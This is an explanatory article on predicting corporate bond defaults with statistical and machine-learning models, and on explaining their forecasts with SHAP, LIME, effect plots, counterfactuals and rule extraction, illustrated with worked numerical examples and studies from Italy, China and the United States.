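# Explainable machine learning for predicting corporate bond defaults, and what credit regulators and investors ask of it

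## How corporate bond default is predicted and who asks for reasons

Predicting corporate default means estimating the chance that a company will fail to pay its debts, using accounts, market prices and other data. Analysts have used statistical formulas to do this since the 1960s. They now also use machine-learning models, which find patterns in past cases with less human guidance, but it is much harder to follow how these models get from a company's figures to a forecast. Explainable machine learning is a set of methods intended to make such forecasts understandable to the people who must act on them.

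A corporate bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces. The company that sells it, called the issuer, receives cash now and promises to pay interest on set dates and repay the loan at the end. Default is a failure to meet a debt obligation, but definitions vary. S&P Global Ratings' *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) includes distressed exchanges, in which a struggling issuer gets its creditors to accept materially less than they were originally promised. These made up 59% of the defaults it counted for 2024. A researcher who counts only bankruptcy filings would class many of the same companies as not having defaulted.

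The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within a set period, usually one year. Lenders multiply it by the share of their money they would lose in a default to get their expected loss. If an issuer has a one-year PD of 2% and bondholders would lose 60% in a default, their expected loss is 1.2% a year, and the bond has to yield at least that much more than a safe one to be worth holding.

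Defaults are rare, partly because investors lend for years at a time only to companies that look able to pay. A company that runs short of cash can also sell assets, cut its dividend or take on new debt before it misses a payment. Of the issuers that S&P rated at the start of 2024, 1.91% defaulted during the year. The rate was 0.03%, or one company, among investment-grade issuers (those rated BBB- or better) and 28.4% in the lowest category, CCC/C. The overall rate also varies with the economy, and rose from 0.37% in 2007 to 4.15% in 2009. S&P Global's *Defaults Down, Credit Quality Up* reports that defaults fell 19% in 2025. First Trust's *Factoid* (2026) quotes a Moody's default rate of 4.3% for speculative-grade issuers (those rated below BBB-) in the year to May 2026, close to the historical average of 4.2%.

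### From the Z-score to logistic regression

Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, published the Z-score in 1968. He took 33 American manufacturers that had filed for bankruptcy between 1946 and 1965 and paired them with 33 survivors of similar size and industry. He then applied discriminant analysis, a technique that looks for the weighted sum that best separates two groups, and cut 22 candidate ratios down to five. Altman (2000), in *Predicting Financial Distress of Companies*, gives the convenient form of the result:

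Z = 1.2X₁ + 1.4X₂ + 3.3X₃ + 0.6X₄ + 1.0X₅

The first three ratios are working capital, retained earnings, and earnings before interest and taxes, each divided by total assets. X₄ is the market value of the company's equity divided by the book value of its liabilities, and X₅ is sales divided by total assets. A lower score means a higher risk of bankruptcy.

Anyone can check the sum by hand. The average bankrupt firm in the sample had ratios of -6.1%, -62.6%, -31.8%, 40.1% and 1.5, so the five terms are -0.07, -0.88, -1.05, +0.24 and +1.50, which total about -0.26. Past and present losses account for nearly all of the negative part of the sum. The survivors' averages give about 4.9. In the original tests a cut-off of 2.675 produced the fewest errors, but Altman later preferred 1.81, the lower edge of what he calls the "zone of ignorance", where the scores of bankrupt and surviving firms overlap.

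Altman's formula correctly classified 95% of the original 66 firms using accounts from the last report before bankruptcy. It identified 72% of the bankrupt firms from accounts one report earlier, and 48% from accounts three years before bankruptcy. Of 120 companies that defaulted on public debt between 1997 and 1999, it identified 94% at the higher cut-off and 84% at the lower. But by 1999 more than a fifth of the American industrial companies in the Compustat database scored below 1.81, in a year when 2.16% of S&P's rated issuers defaulted. The two populations differ, but hardly by enough to explain that gap, so most of the low scores must have been false alarms. Altman had fitted his weights to a sample in which half the firms were bankrupt.

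Robert Merton, an economist, started from the structure of the company's finances instead of a list of ratios. The model in Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, can be set out with two quantities, as the documentation of the software package merton does. A company has assets worth A and owes a single debt D on a fixed date. If the assets are worth more than the debt on that date, the shareholders pay the bondholders and keep A − D. If they are worth less, limited liability lets the shareholders walk away, and the bondholders take whatever is there. The shareholders therefore receive

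max(A − D, 0)

which is exactly what a call option pays, here an option to buy the company's assets at the price D. In an interview for CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004), Merton used the mathematician's word for the match between equity in an indebted company and a call option: the two are isomorphic.

The match is useful because nobody can observe the market value of a company's assets directly, whereas share prices are public. Option-pricing theory links the price and volatility of an option to the value and volatility of the thing underneath it. An analyst can run that link backwards, from the share price and its volatility to the assets and theirs, and then calculate the distance to default:

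DD = [ln(A/D) + (μ − σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

Here μ is the expected growth rate of the assets, σ their volatility and T the time until the debt is due. The result is the number of standard deviations between the company and default, and under Merton's assumptions the PD is the area under the normal curve beyond that point. A company with assets of 100, debt of 60 due in one year, expected growth of 5% and volatility of 25% has a distance to default of 2.1 and a PD of about 1.7%. If volatility rises to 40% and nothing else changes, the distance falls to 1.2 and the PD rises to about 11%.

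The firm KMV turned this calculation into a commercial product. Moody's bought KMV in 2002 and sells the resulting figure as the Expected Default Frequency, according to the online textbook chapter *Structural Models*. Central banks also use the idea. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Default Risk Among Australian Listed Corporations* (2015) describes a version for monitoring the health of the corporate sector as a whole. The evidence is mixed on how well the measure works for single companies. It ranks companies by risk better than it estimates the level of risk, as *Robustness of Distance to Default* notes. Bharath and Shumway (2008), in *Forecasting Default with the Merton Distance to Default Model*, found that a statistical model with additional variables beat Merton's probabilities on data not used for fitting. They judged Merton's functional form useful but not sufficient on its own.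 The Bank of England paper *Chronicle of a death foretold* reports that investors and academics still routinely use both Z-scores and Expected Default Frequencies.

Logistic regression, the usual benchmark today, takes any set of inputs and returns a probability. Its equation is linear in the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of survival:

ln[PD / (1 − PD)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

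Each x is an input such as leverage (debt relative to assets), and the software chooses each weight β so that the forecasts fit past defaults as closely as possible. The weights are easy to interpret in terms of odds. If an input has a weight of 0.7, a one-unit rise roughly doubles the odds of default, whatever the company's other figures are. That rise would take a PD of 1% to about 2%, and a PD of 20% to about 33%.

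A weakness of plain logistic regression is that it gives every one-percentage-point fall in profits the same effect on the log-odds of default. Raab (2022), in *Machine Learning in Credit Risk Management*, points out that a fall from zero to -1% raises a company's default risk more than a fall from 10% to 9%. An analyst can account for this by transforming the input first, but has to know that the relationship is nonlinear.

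### How tree ensembles make a forecast

A decision tree finds such bends automatically. It sorts companies by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether debt exceeds 70% of assets and, if so, whether the company lost money last year. The training software picks the questions and thresholds that best separate past defaulters from survivors. Each company ends up in one of the final groups, called leaves, and its PD is the share of past companies in that leaf that defaulted. A single tree is easy to read but tends to fit chance patterns in its training data. Tree ensembles reduce this problem by combining many trees, in two main ways.

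A random forest grows its trees independently:

1. The software draws a random sample of the past cases.
2. It grows a tree on that sample, and at each split it considers only a random handful of the inputs.
3. It repeats both steps, typically several hundred times.
4. For a new company, it averages the PDs from all the trees.

Since each tree has seen different data, the errors partly cancel in the average.

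Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence. It starts with the same forecast for every company, based on the overall default rate, and measures the error for each one. It fits a small tree to these errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the forecast, and fits the next tree to the errors that remain. After hundreds of rounds, a company's forecast is the starting value plus many small corrections. Default models add these up in log-odds and convert the total into a PD, as logistic regression does. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular programs for gradient boosting. XGBoost, for instance, penalizes needlessly complicated trees.

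Ensembles capture interactions between variables as well as nonlinear effects. For example, heavy debt may matter little for a company with plenty of cash and a great deal for one without, and an ensemble can learn this without anyone specifying it. A person can read any single tree, but people call the whole model a black box because no one can follow five hundred trees at once to see why their total came to 3.2% for a particular issuer.

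### Judging forecasts of a rare event

A default model has to do two separate things well, and the first is to rank companies by risk. Suppose an analyst flags every company whose probability of default (PD) exceeds some cut-off. The hit rate is the share of defaulters flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of survivors flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates, and plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate traces a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random survivor. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

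Rating agencies report the same measure on another scale, the Gini ratio, which is twice the AUC minus one. S&P's one-year Gini of 89.4% for 2024 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.95. Letter grades, which predate machine learning, score this high partly because almost any method can tell an AAA issuer from a CCC one. AUCs are therefore hard to compare across samples with different mixes of companies.

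PDs should also be calibrated, so that about 2% of companies with a PD of 2% default. A model can rank companies perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every PD leaves the AUC unchanged but makes every company look half as likely to default. Researchers often summarise how well PDs match outcomes with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the PD and the outcome, counted as 1 for default and 0 for survival. Lower is better, but when defaults are rare, even a model that can't tell issuers apart scores low. If 0.77% of issuers default, a model that assigns 0.77% to all of them gets a Brier score of about 0.0076. The score is therefore mainly useful for comparing models on the same data.

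Statisticians call this scarcity of defaulters class imbalance. Raab's American data contain 2,694 defaults in more than 2.8 million monthly observations, or roughly one in 1,045. *A Framework for Interpreting Machine Learning Models in Bond Default Risk Prediction* (2026) uses a sample of 6,471 Chinese bond issuers, of which 50, or 0.77%, defaulted in 2019. Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are correct, is not a useful measure on such data, because a model that never predicted a default would be right for 99.2% of the Chinese issuers.

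The same numbers show how even a good model fares. Imagine one that catches 90% of defaulters and wrongly flags only 5% of survivors:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Survived | 321 | 6,100 | 6,421 |
| Total | 366 | 6,105 | 6,471 |

Of the model's 366 alarms, 45 are right, or about 12%, and the other 321 issuers do not default. This low share is due more to the rarity of defaults than to the model. Among CCC/C issuers, whose default rate is 28.4%, the same hit rate and false alarm rate would make about 88% of the alarms correct. In practice the false alarm rate would be higher in that category, because the issuers that survive also look weak. A portfolio manager who sold every flagged bond would be selling mostly sound ones. To tell the 45 from the 321, she needs more than the alarm itself, and the reasons behind each alarm are an obvious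 place to look.

The choice of test data matters as much as the choice of measure. A random split puts companies from the same years in both the training and test sets, so the model is tested under economic conditions it was trained on. An out-of-time test uses a later period. Raab trained on 70% of the observations from 1975 to 2007, tested on the remaining 30%, and then tested again on data from 2008 onwards, which includes the financial crisis. The later test is closer to what a bank or investor has to do. The Chinese sample covers one year of defaults, and the researchers held back a random fifth of it, which would contain about ten defaulters. Catching one more or one fewer changes the hit rate by about ten percentage points, and the test cannot show how well a model would predict defaults the following year.

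### Who wants reasons, and what kind

Interpretability and explainability are often confused. Interpretability is how well a person can understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is how well someone can explain the model's output to a person, whether or not that person can follow the workings. A logistic regression with eight inputs is interpretable, while a boosted ensemble is not. The ensemble may still be explainable if a post hoc explanation, which is computed by probing the trained model, gives a fair account of its forecasts.

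Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, find that official bodies have no agreed definition of explainability. American regulators define it by how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD focuses on whether the people affected can understand how an outcome came about. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as how well someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which is closer to what others call interpretability. A bank that provides a chart of influential inputs could plausibly meet one of these standards but not another.

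Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all issuers, for instance that leverage matters most overall. A local explanation covers a single forecast, such as why one issuer's PD is high when half its debt falls due within the year. Neither can replace the other. An input that raises predicted risk for some companies and lowers it for others may have an average effect near zero and still determine individual forecasts.

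The kind of explanation needed depends on who is asking. Model validators, the staff who check a bank's models independently of the people who built them, want to know whether the model is conceptually sound or relies on a chance pattern in the data. They mostly need global explanations, with local ones as spot checks. Bank supervisors ask whether the bank understands its own model well enough to rely on it, especially where approved banks use their own PDs to set their capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think supervisors are unlikely to trust results that nobody can understand. They add that many guidelines also expect directors and senior managers to understand and challenge the models.

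Bond investors want to know why an issuer's PD has gone up and whether the price of its bonds already reflects the rise. A rating agency has to combine the model's output with judgements that are not in the accounts. Raab notes that Moody's weighs management quality, business strategy and market position alongside the numbers. Its analysts therefore need to know whether a high PD reflects something they have already counted. The issuer wants to know what it would have to change. The natural answer is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would change the output, such as the amount of debt the issuer would need to repay for its PD to fall below a lender's cut-off.

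Researchers and regulators have taken three positions on how to meet these demands. The first is to train the most accurate model available and explain its forecasts afterwards with tools such as SHAP and LIME. The second is to use only models that people can read directly. The third, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues favour under certain conditions, is to accept a model with limited explainability where it performs better, and to contain the risk through testing, monitoring and limits on its use.

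## Explaining complex models after they are trained

Supporters of post hoc explanation want to use the most accurate model they can train and explain its forecasts afterwards, which leaves the forecasts unchanged. They argue that lenders and bond investors lose money when a forecast is wrong, so it makes little sense to accept a worse forecast because its formula is easier to read. "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," write Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, but a tree ensemble is too complicated to serve as its own explanation. The analyst therefore builds a second, simpler model that approximates it.

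Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue for explanation methods that work on any model. A bank can then compare a random forest, a neural network and a logistic regression with the same tool, and keep the tool when it replaces the model. They also use explanations to find faults that test scores miss. One classifier, trained to sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. A default model could have a similar fault if, for example, its data included a field that banks fill in only once a company is in trouble.

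In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue that a tree ensemble can be more interpretable than a linear model. They simulated a medical outcome that depended only on age and body mass index, and made the relationship steadily less linear. The logistic regression became less accurate and also began to put weight on inputs unrelated to the outcome, so its weights were easy to read but misleading. In such cases Lundberg and colleagues prefer boosted trees even if the two models are equally accurate. A linear default model could mislead in the same way if the analyst overlooked the nonlinear effect of profits.

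Lextrait (2021) argues in *Scaling up SME's credit scoring scope with LightGBM* that the models banks now use to estimate default probabilities for small companies are too simple, and that LightGBM combined with SHAP can offer both predictive power and explanations. This approach depends on the explanations being accurate, and critics object that they can be unstable or misdescribe the model.

### Dividing a forecast with SHAP

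SHAP borrows a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. Here the inputs take the place of the people, and the thing to share out is the gap between one issuer's PD and the average PD. The share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the PD that the model gives on average when only the inputs in S are known. The second bracket is therefore the change in PD from learning input i as well. The first bracket is a weight. If someone revealed the inputs one at a time in random order, it would be the chance that exactly the inputs in S came before i.

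Take a model with two inputs, leverage and interest coverage (earnings divided by the interest bill). The average PD is 2%. For one issuer, knowing only its leverage gives 5%, knowing only its coverage gives 4%, and knowing both gives 12%. There are two possible orders, each with a weight of one half:

| Order | Points from leverage | Points from coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage first | 5 − 2 = 3 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
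| Coverage first | 12 − 4 = 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Leverage gets 5.5 percentage points and coverage 4.5, which add up to the 10-point gap between 2% and 12%.

The averaging matters because the two inputs reinforce each other. Leverage alone adds 3 points and coverage alone adds 2, while the remaining 5 appear only when both are present. SHAP splits these 5 points equally between the two inputs. Lundberg and colleagues also define SHAP interaction values, which report the joint effect separately. Part of this joint effect arises from measuring in PDs. A logistic regression with the same separate effects on the odds and no interaction term would already give a PD of 9.7%. Many programs for boosted trees therefore compute SHAP values in log-odds, where such effects add up, but few people outside the field can interpret the result.

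Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a forecast as a sum of contributions, Shapley's rule is the only one with these three properties. The contributions add up to the forecast (local accuracy). A missing input gets a contribution of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall (consistency). An older shortcut for trees lacked consistency because it credited inputs only in the order in which a tree tested them. For the issuer above, leverage would get 3 points from a tree that tested leverage first and 8 from one that tested coverage first.

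The drawback is the amount of computation. A model with 26 inputs has about 67 million possible sets of inputs, and most programs can only sample from them. Lundberg and colleagues used the structure of decision trees to compute exact values quickly. They estimated that, for one of their medical datasets, sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce basic explanations and more than three years to produce interaction values.

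Programs also need a way to treat an input as unknown. They usually substitute values from other companies and average the resulting predicted default probabilities. Ideally, these companies would resemble the issuer in the inputs already known. Many programs draw from all companies instead, which is simpler but assumes that the inputs are unrelated. For example, a company with heavy debt may be assigned the interest bill of a company with no debt.

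SHAP values explain single forecasts, but averaging their absolute values over many companies gives a global explanation. *Bankruptcy Prediction from 10-K Narratives* (2026) does this for a model that combines financial measures with a stress score taken from the text of American companies' annual reports. The text score accounted for 39% of the total, ahead of company size at 26% and leverage at 20%. Its average absolute contribution was 0.55 in log-odds, which multiplies or divides the odds of bankruptcy by about 1.7. The researchers warn that these figures describe how the model uses its inputs and are not causal effects. They use separate tests to judge whether the text score improves the forecasts.

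Explanations can also be used to group borrowers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Credit Risk Management* (Bussmann and Giudici, 2021) sorts 15,000 small and medium-sized loan applicants into groups with similar Shapley values. Two companies with the same probability of default can end up in different groups, one risky because of its debts and the other because of its losses.

### Fitting a simple model around one forecast

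LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It relies on the fact that a curved surface looks nearly flat from close up, so a simple formula can imitate a complex model for companies very similar to the one in question. Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of issuer x as

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], over all g in G

Here f is the black box and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models, usually weighted sums of a few inputs. L measures how badly g reproduces the forecasts of f near the issuer, and πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs that g uses. "Argmin" means that LIME picks the g with the smallest total. The procedure has three steps:

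1. **Perturb.** The software creates thousands of variations on the issuer by altering its inputs, for instance cutting leverage from 80% to 74% and raising coverage from 1.5 to 1.9. It runs each variation through the black box to get a PD.
2. **Weight.** Each variation gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real issuer and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. If σ is 1, a variation at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78 and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.
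3. **Fit.** The software selects a handful of inputs and fits a weighted regression to the PDs. Its coefficients are the explanation.

A leverage coefficient of 0.4 would mean that, for companies much like this one, each extra percentage point of leverage adds about 0.4 points to the PD. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one forecast from a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 variations. But if the PD jumps at a threshold close to the issuer's own figures, no straight line will fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the quality of the fit and showing it to the user with the explanation.

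Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME and SHAP both explain a forecast as a sum of contributions, but that LIME's contributions need not add up to the forecast because its weights are chosen by rule of thumb. They derived the weights that make the same kind of regression return Shapley values. In the two-input example, these weights fix the starting point at 2% and the total at 12%, and the regression fits the two PDs in between, 5% and 4%, as closely as possible. If leverage gets a points, coverage gets 10 − a, and the errors are 3 − a and a − 8. The sum of their squares is smallest when a is 5.5, which is leverage's Shapley value.

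*A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Zhang, Chen and Tian, 2025) applied both methods to Chinese bond issuers and compared the results.

### Plotting the effect of an input

A chart of how the PD changes with one input is often more useful to a model validator than a list of contributions. The statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the best-known version, the partial dependence plot, in 2001. To find the height of the curve at a leverage of 60%, the analyst sets every company's leverage to 60%, leaves its other figures alone, and averages the PDs that the model then gives:

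f̄(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, zₖ)

Here zₖ stands for the other inputs of company k, and the sum runs over all n companies. Repeating this at other levels of leverage traces the curve.

Apley (2016) explains in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that the method is unreliable when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses both cash as a share of total assets and cash as a share of short-term debt. If the method sets the first to 40% for a company where the second is 1%, it creates a company whose short-term debt is 40 times its total assets. The training data contain nothing like it, so the model's PD for it is more or less arbitrary, and the method includes many such PDs in its average.

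Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects plot, uses only small changes to real companies:

1. Sort the companies by the input and divide them into intervals.
2. For each company in an interval, calculate its PD with the input at the upper edge of the interval and again at the lower edge, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

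If the average differences for leverage are 0.1 points between 40% and 50%, 0.2 between 50% and 60%, 0.6 between 60% and 70% and 2.1 between 70% and 80%, the curve rises 3 points in total, mostly between 70% and 80%. The method never assigns a leverage of 80% to a company with leverage of 45%, so the model rarely has to extrapolate. The method also needs much less computation than partial dependence.

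### Finding what would have to change

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations as a way for people to understand automated decisions, contest them, or get a different result next time. The software searches for a new set of inputs x′ that is as close as possible to the real inputs x and meets a target:

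minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ target

Suppose the issuer with a PD of 12% has debt equal to 80% of its assets and interest coverage of 1.5, and a lender will accept a PD of at most 5%. The search might find that the PD reaches 5% if debt falls to 65% of assets, if coverage rises to 3, or if debt falls to 72% of assets and coverage rises to 2.2. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how the analyst measures distance. *Explainable bank failure prediction models* (2024) notes that there may be unlimited valid answers, and compares them by whether they achieve the target, how large the change is, how many inputs it involves, and how realistic it is.

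Realism is hard to ensure because a company's figures are connected. If the issuer has assets of $1 billion, it can cut its leverage to 65% by selling $150 million of new shares to repay debt. If it sells assets to repay debt instead, it has to repay about $429 million, because its total assets shrink too. Either way its interest bill falls, so coverage is likely to change as well. A search that alters only leverage does not account for these related changes.

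Wang, Chen and Florescu (2021), in *A Sparsity Algorithm with Applications to Corporate Credit Rating*, applied the method to American companies in healthcare, information technology and finance. They trained a neural network to predict S&P ratings from the companies' quarterly accounts, then searched for the fewest changes that would raise a company's predicted rating by one notch. They excluded accounting items that a company could not feasibly change, such as goodwill or flood losses, which cut the list from nearly 300 items to 86 or 87. Their final version still recommended many changes, with an average of 23 in healthcare, 25 in information technology and 33 in finance.

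They then checked the recommendations against companies that did get an upgrade in the following quarter. The companies had changed 61% of the recommended items in healthcare, 53% in information technology and 37% in finance. Picking items at random would have matched better, since the same companies changed about 68%, 71% and 56% of all the changeable items. An earlier version of the algorithm, which ignored items with a value of zero, matched 77% to 87% of the time, but it recommended 54 to 60 changes. Neither version shows that making the changes would bring an upgrade, because the search only finds changes that would alter the model's output, and the rating agency makes its own decision.

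### Explaining a random forest of Italian defaults

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Cascarino, Moscatelli and Parlapiano, 2022), a Bank of Italy paper, applied several of these methods to company defaults at national scale. The study is almost five years old and is mainly useful as a detailed early example. It used the same tools to explain a logistic regression and a random forest, which earlier Bank of Italy research had found to be the more accurate model. The training data covered 327,410 non-financial companies and their defaults in 2019, and the test data covered 330,093 and their defaults in 2020. A company counted as in default if more than 5% of its credit was non-performing for at least three months of the year. The inputs were financial ratios from company accounts, basic facts such as sector and region, and data from the national credit register, which records how much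 of its available bank credit each company is using.

To find out which inputs mattered overall, they used permutation importance, which means shuffling one input's values at random among the companies and running the model again. They measured how far the AUC fell and how much the individual PDs moved. The two measures can disagree. A record of past bad loans was the fifth most important input for the forest's AUC, yet shuffling it barely moved the average PD, because only about 1% of companies had such a record, though it was a strong warning for those that did. The opposite pattern, where an input moves the PDs a lot but adds little to the AUC, can be a sign that a model has fitted chance patterns. Only value added relative to total assets looked suspicious in this way.

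Both models relied heavily on how much of its credit a company had drawn. The logistic regression used little else, whereas the forest also made considerable use of the accounts, especially cash ratios. Accumulated local effects plots suggest that this is because the forest fitted a nonlinear relationship between every input and default. The PD rose sharply once cash fell below 25% of short-term debt, and it climbed faster as a company approached its credit limit. The curve for sales growth was U-shaped, with higher PDs for both shrinking and very fast-growing companies, but the logistic regression could fit only a steady decline in PD as sales growth increased. Cascarino and colleagues suggest that very fast growth often follows an unusually bad year and is therefore a sign of unstable business.

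They used Shapley values to explain the PDs of three borrowers, which the forest put at 0.4%, 1.5% and 5%. The riskiest was a tiny company with assets of €124,000. The table shows six of its 26 inputs, with contributions in percentage points:

| Input | Borrower | Median | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit lines drawn | 98% | 1% | +1.71 | +3.25 |
| Interest expenses / cash flow | 1.00 | 0.13 | +0.73 | +0.84 |
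| Share of all credit drawn | 98% | 75% | +0.69 | +1.30 |
| Cash / short-term debt | 4% | 11% | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| Sales growth | 75% | 3% | +0.33 | −0.28 |
| Has a credit line | Yes | Yes | 0.00 | −1.43 |

The forest's 26 contributions sum to 3.2 percentage points, which raises the PD from the average of 1.9% to about 5%. A loan officer could make sense of this, because the company has used up its credit and interest takes all its cash flow. Sales growth of 75% raises the forest's PD because of the U-shape, but lowers the regression's.

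Some of the other differences between the models are smaller than they look. The regression adds almost twice as many points as the forest for the drawn credit line, but it also subtracts 1.43 points because the company has a credit line at all. Together these add 1.82 points, close to the forest's 1.71. Cash is also split across two inputs. For the safest borrower, the forest subtracted 0.72 points for cash relative to short-term debt and added 0.27 for cash relative to total assets. Someone who saw only the second figure might conclude that holding cash raises the risk of default. It is safer to add up the contributions of overlapping inputs before interpreting them.

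Cascarino and colleagues also retrained the forest for each year from 2009 to 2019. Drawn credit was the most important input throughout. Cash relative to short-term debt gained the most importance during 2012 and 2013, when defaults peaked after the European sovereign debt crisis, but the general shapes of the curves hardly changed. A supervisor could use this kind of monitoring to check whether a bank's model works the same way after a shock.

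These borrowers are very different from the typical bond issuer. The median company had assets of about €1.1 million, and an investor would seldom have its credit-register data. More recent studies are closer to the bond market. *Default Risk Identification of Chinese Corporate Bonds Using Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses LightGBM and SHAP on Chinese bonds that defaulted between 2014 and 2024, and again finds that cash relative to assets plays a critical role. Nguyen, Viviani and Ben Jabeur apply SHAP to corporate bankruptcy in *Bankruptcy prediction using machine learning and Shapley additive explanations*. *Identifying Evidence Subgraphs for Financial Risk Detection* (2025) adapts counterfactual reasoning to networks of company data.

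### Turning a model into rules

All these methods explain a model through numbers or curves. Rule extraction instead produces a short list of if-then statements that imitates the model's decisions. *Evolutionary Rule Extraction from Corporate Default Prediction Models* (Fabbretti, Pasquino and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a new method of this kind, DEXiRE-EVO. The paper tests it on 50,718 small and medium-sized Italian companies, of which 6,695 went bankrupt between 2015 and 2024. Each observation pairs one company's figures for one year with whether it went bankrupt the next year, which happened in 1.4% of observations.

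Four models were first trained on 70% of the companies, tuned on 20% and tested on the remaining 10%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defaulters and the share of survivors that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. PR-AUC summarises what share of a model's default predictions are correct as the analyst lowers the cut-off, and guessing scores about 0.014 on these data.

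| Model | Balanced accuracy | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.551 | 0.016 |
| Neural network | 0.852 | 0.262 |
| Random forest | 0.880 | 0.390 |
| XGBoost | 0.901 | 0.429 |

XGBoost did best, but the logistic regression hardly improved on guessing, which is suspicious because it had the kind of ratios that analysts have used with some success since Altman. One likely reason is that Fabbretti and colleagues coded regions, sectors and legal forms as ordered numbers. Tree models can handle this, but a regression treats region 8 as twice region 4. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the gain from machine learning. The test companies also come from the same years as the training companies, so this is not an out-of-time test.

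Removing inflation, regional growth and sector default rates lowered XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.366. Adding measures of each company's past averages and volatility to the full set of inputs raised it to 0.449.

DEXiRE-EVO then treats the finished XGBoost model as fixed and looks for rules in three stages:

1. It estimates how much each input matters to each forecast, with a method called contextual importance and utility (CIU).
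2. It creates 120 random sets of rules and improves them by imitating evolution. The better sets survive and exchange parts, and random mutations alter a threshold, swap one input for another, or add or delete a condition. This continues for up to 500 generations.
3. It keeps the sets that no other set beats on both of two goals, and from these selects one that matches XGBoost closely and is still readable.

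The first goal is fidelity, the balanced accuracy with which the rules reproduce XGBoost's classifications. The second is that the rules should use the inputs that CIU rates as important. Average fidelity was between 0.854 and 0.859, depending on the set of inputs, compared with 0.832 for the older DEXiRE method. The match with CIU also improved, from 0.444 to an average of 0.684, though this was expected because the method optimises it directly.

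The simplest of the published examples classifies a company as a future defaulter if either of these conditions holds:

- it is at least 9 but less than 41 years old, and its retained earnings are below −8% of total assets;
- it is at least 9 years old, and its cash flow is no more than 2% of total assets.

All other companies are classified as safe. Another example has nearly the same cash-flow condition and two others. One flags companies aged 9 to 55 whose short-term debts exceed their short-term assets by at least 74% of total assets. The other flags larger companies aged 56 or more in sectors with a default rate of at least 3%. A third example, from the version with historical data, flags companies over eight years old with low sales relative to assets and persistently weak cash flow. Fabbretti and colleagues think the age limits make economic sense, because odd-looking ratios are common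 in young companies and more worrying in established ones. Retained earnings and working capital were also two of Altman's five ratios. The researchers chose five examples from a sample of 21, partly for their high fidelity and match with CIU, rather than at random.

Even with a fidelity of 0.854, the rules can disagree with XGBoost on more than half of the companies they flag as likely to default. Suppose XGBoost correctly classifies 90% of defaulters and 90% of survivors, and the rules reproduce 85.4% of its default predictions and 85.4% of its survival predictions. Out of 1,000 observations, XGBoost would flag about 111. The rules would flag 95 of those and about 130 others. For those 130, the rules would explain a decision that the model never made.

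Fabbretti and colleagues do not report how accurately the rules identify actual defaults. If the disagreements with XGBoost were unrelated to which companies later failed, the rules' balanced accuracy would be about 0.78, well below XGBoost's 0.90. Testing the rules on the held-back companies would give the actual figure, which could be higher or lower. The rules also give only a yes-or-no prediction, so an investor who wants to know whether a bond's yield covers its expected loss would still need XGBoost's PD.

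## Using models that people can read directly

The rules that researchers extracted from XGBoost in the Italian bankruptcy study can misdescribe the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that every post hoc explanation has this defect. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, it would give the same forecasts in a form people can read, and nobody would need the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some cases, and the user cannot be sure which. She concludes that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can understand in the first place.

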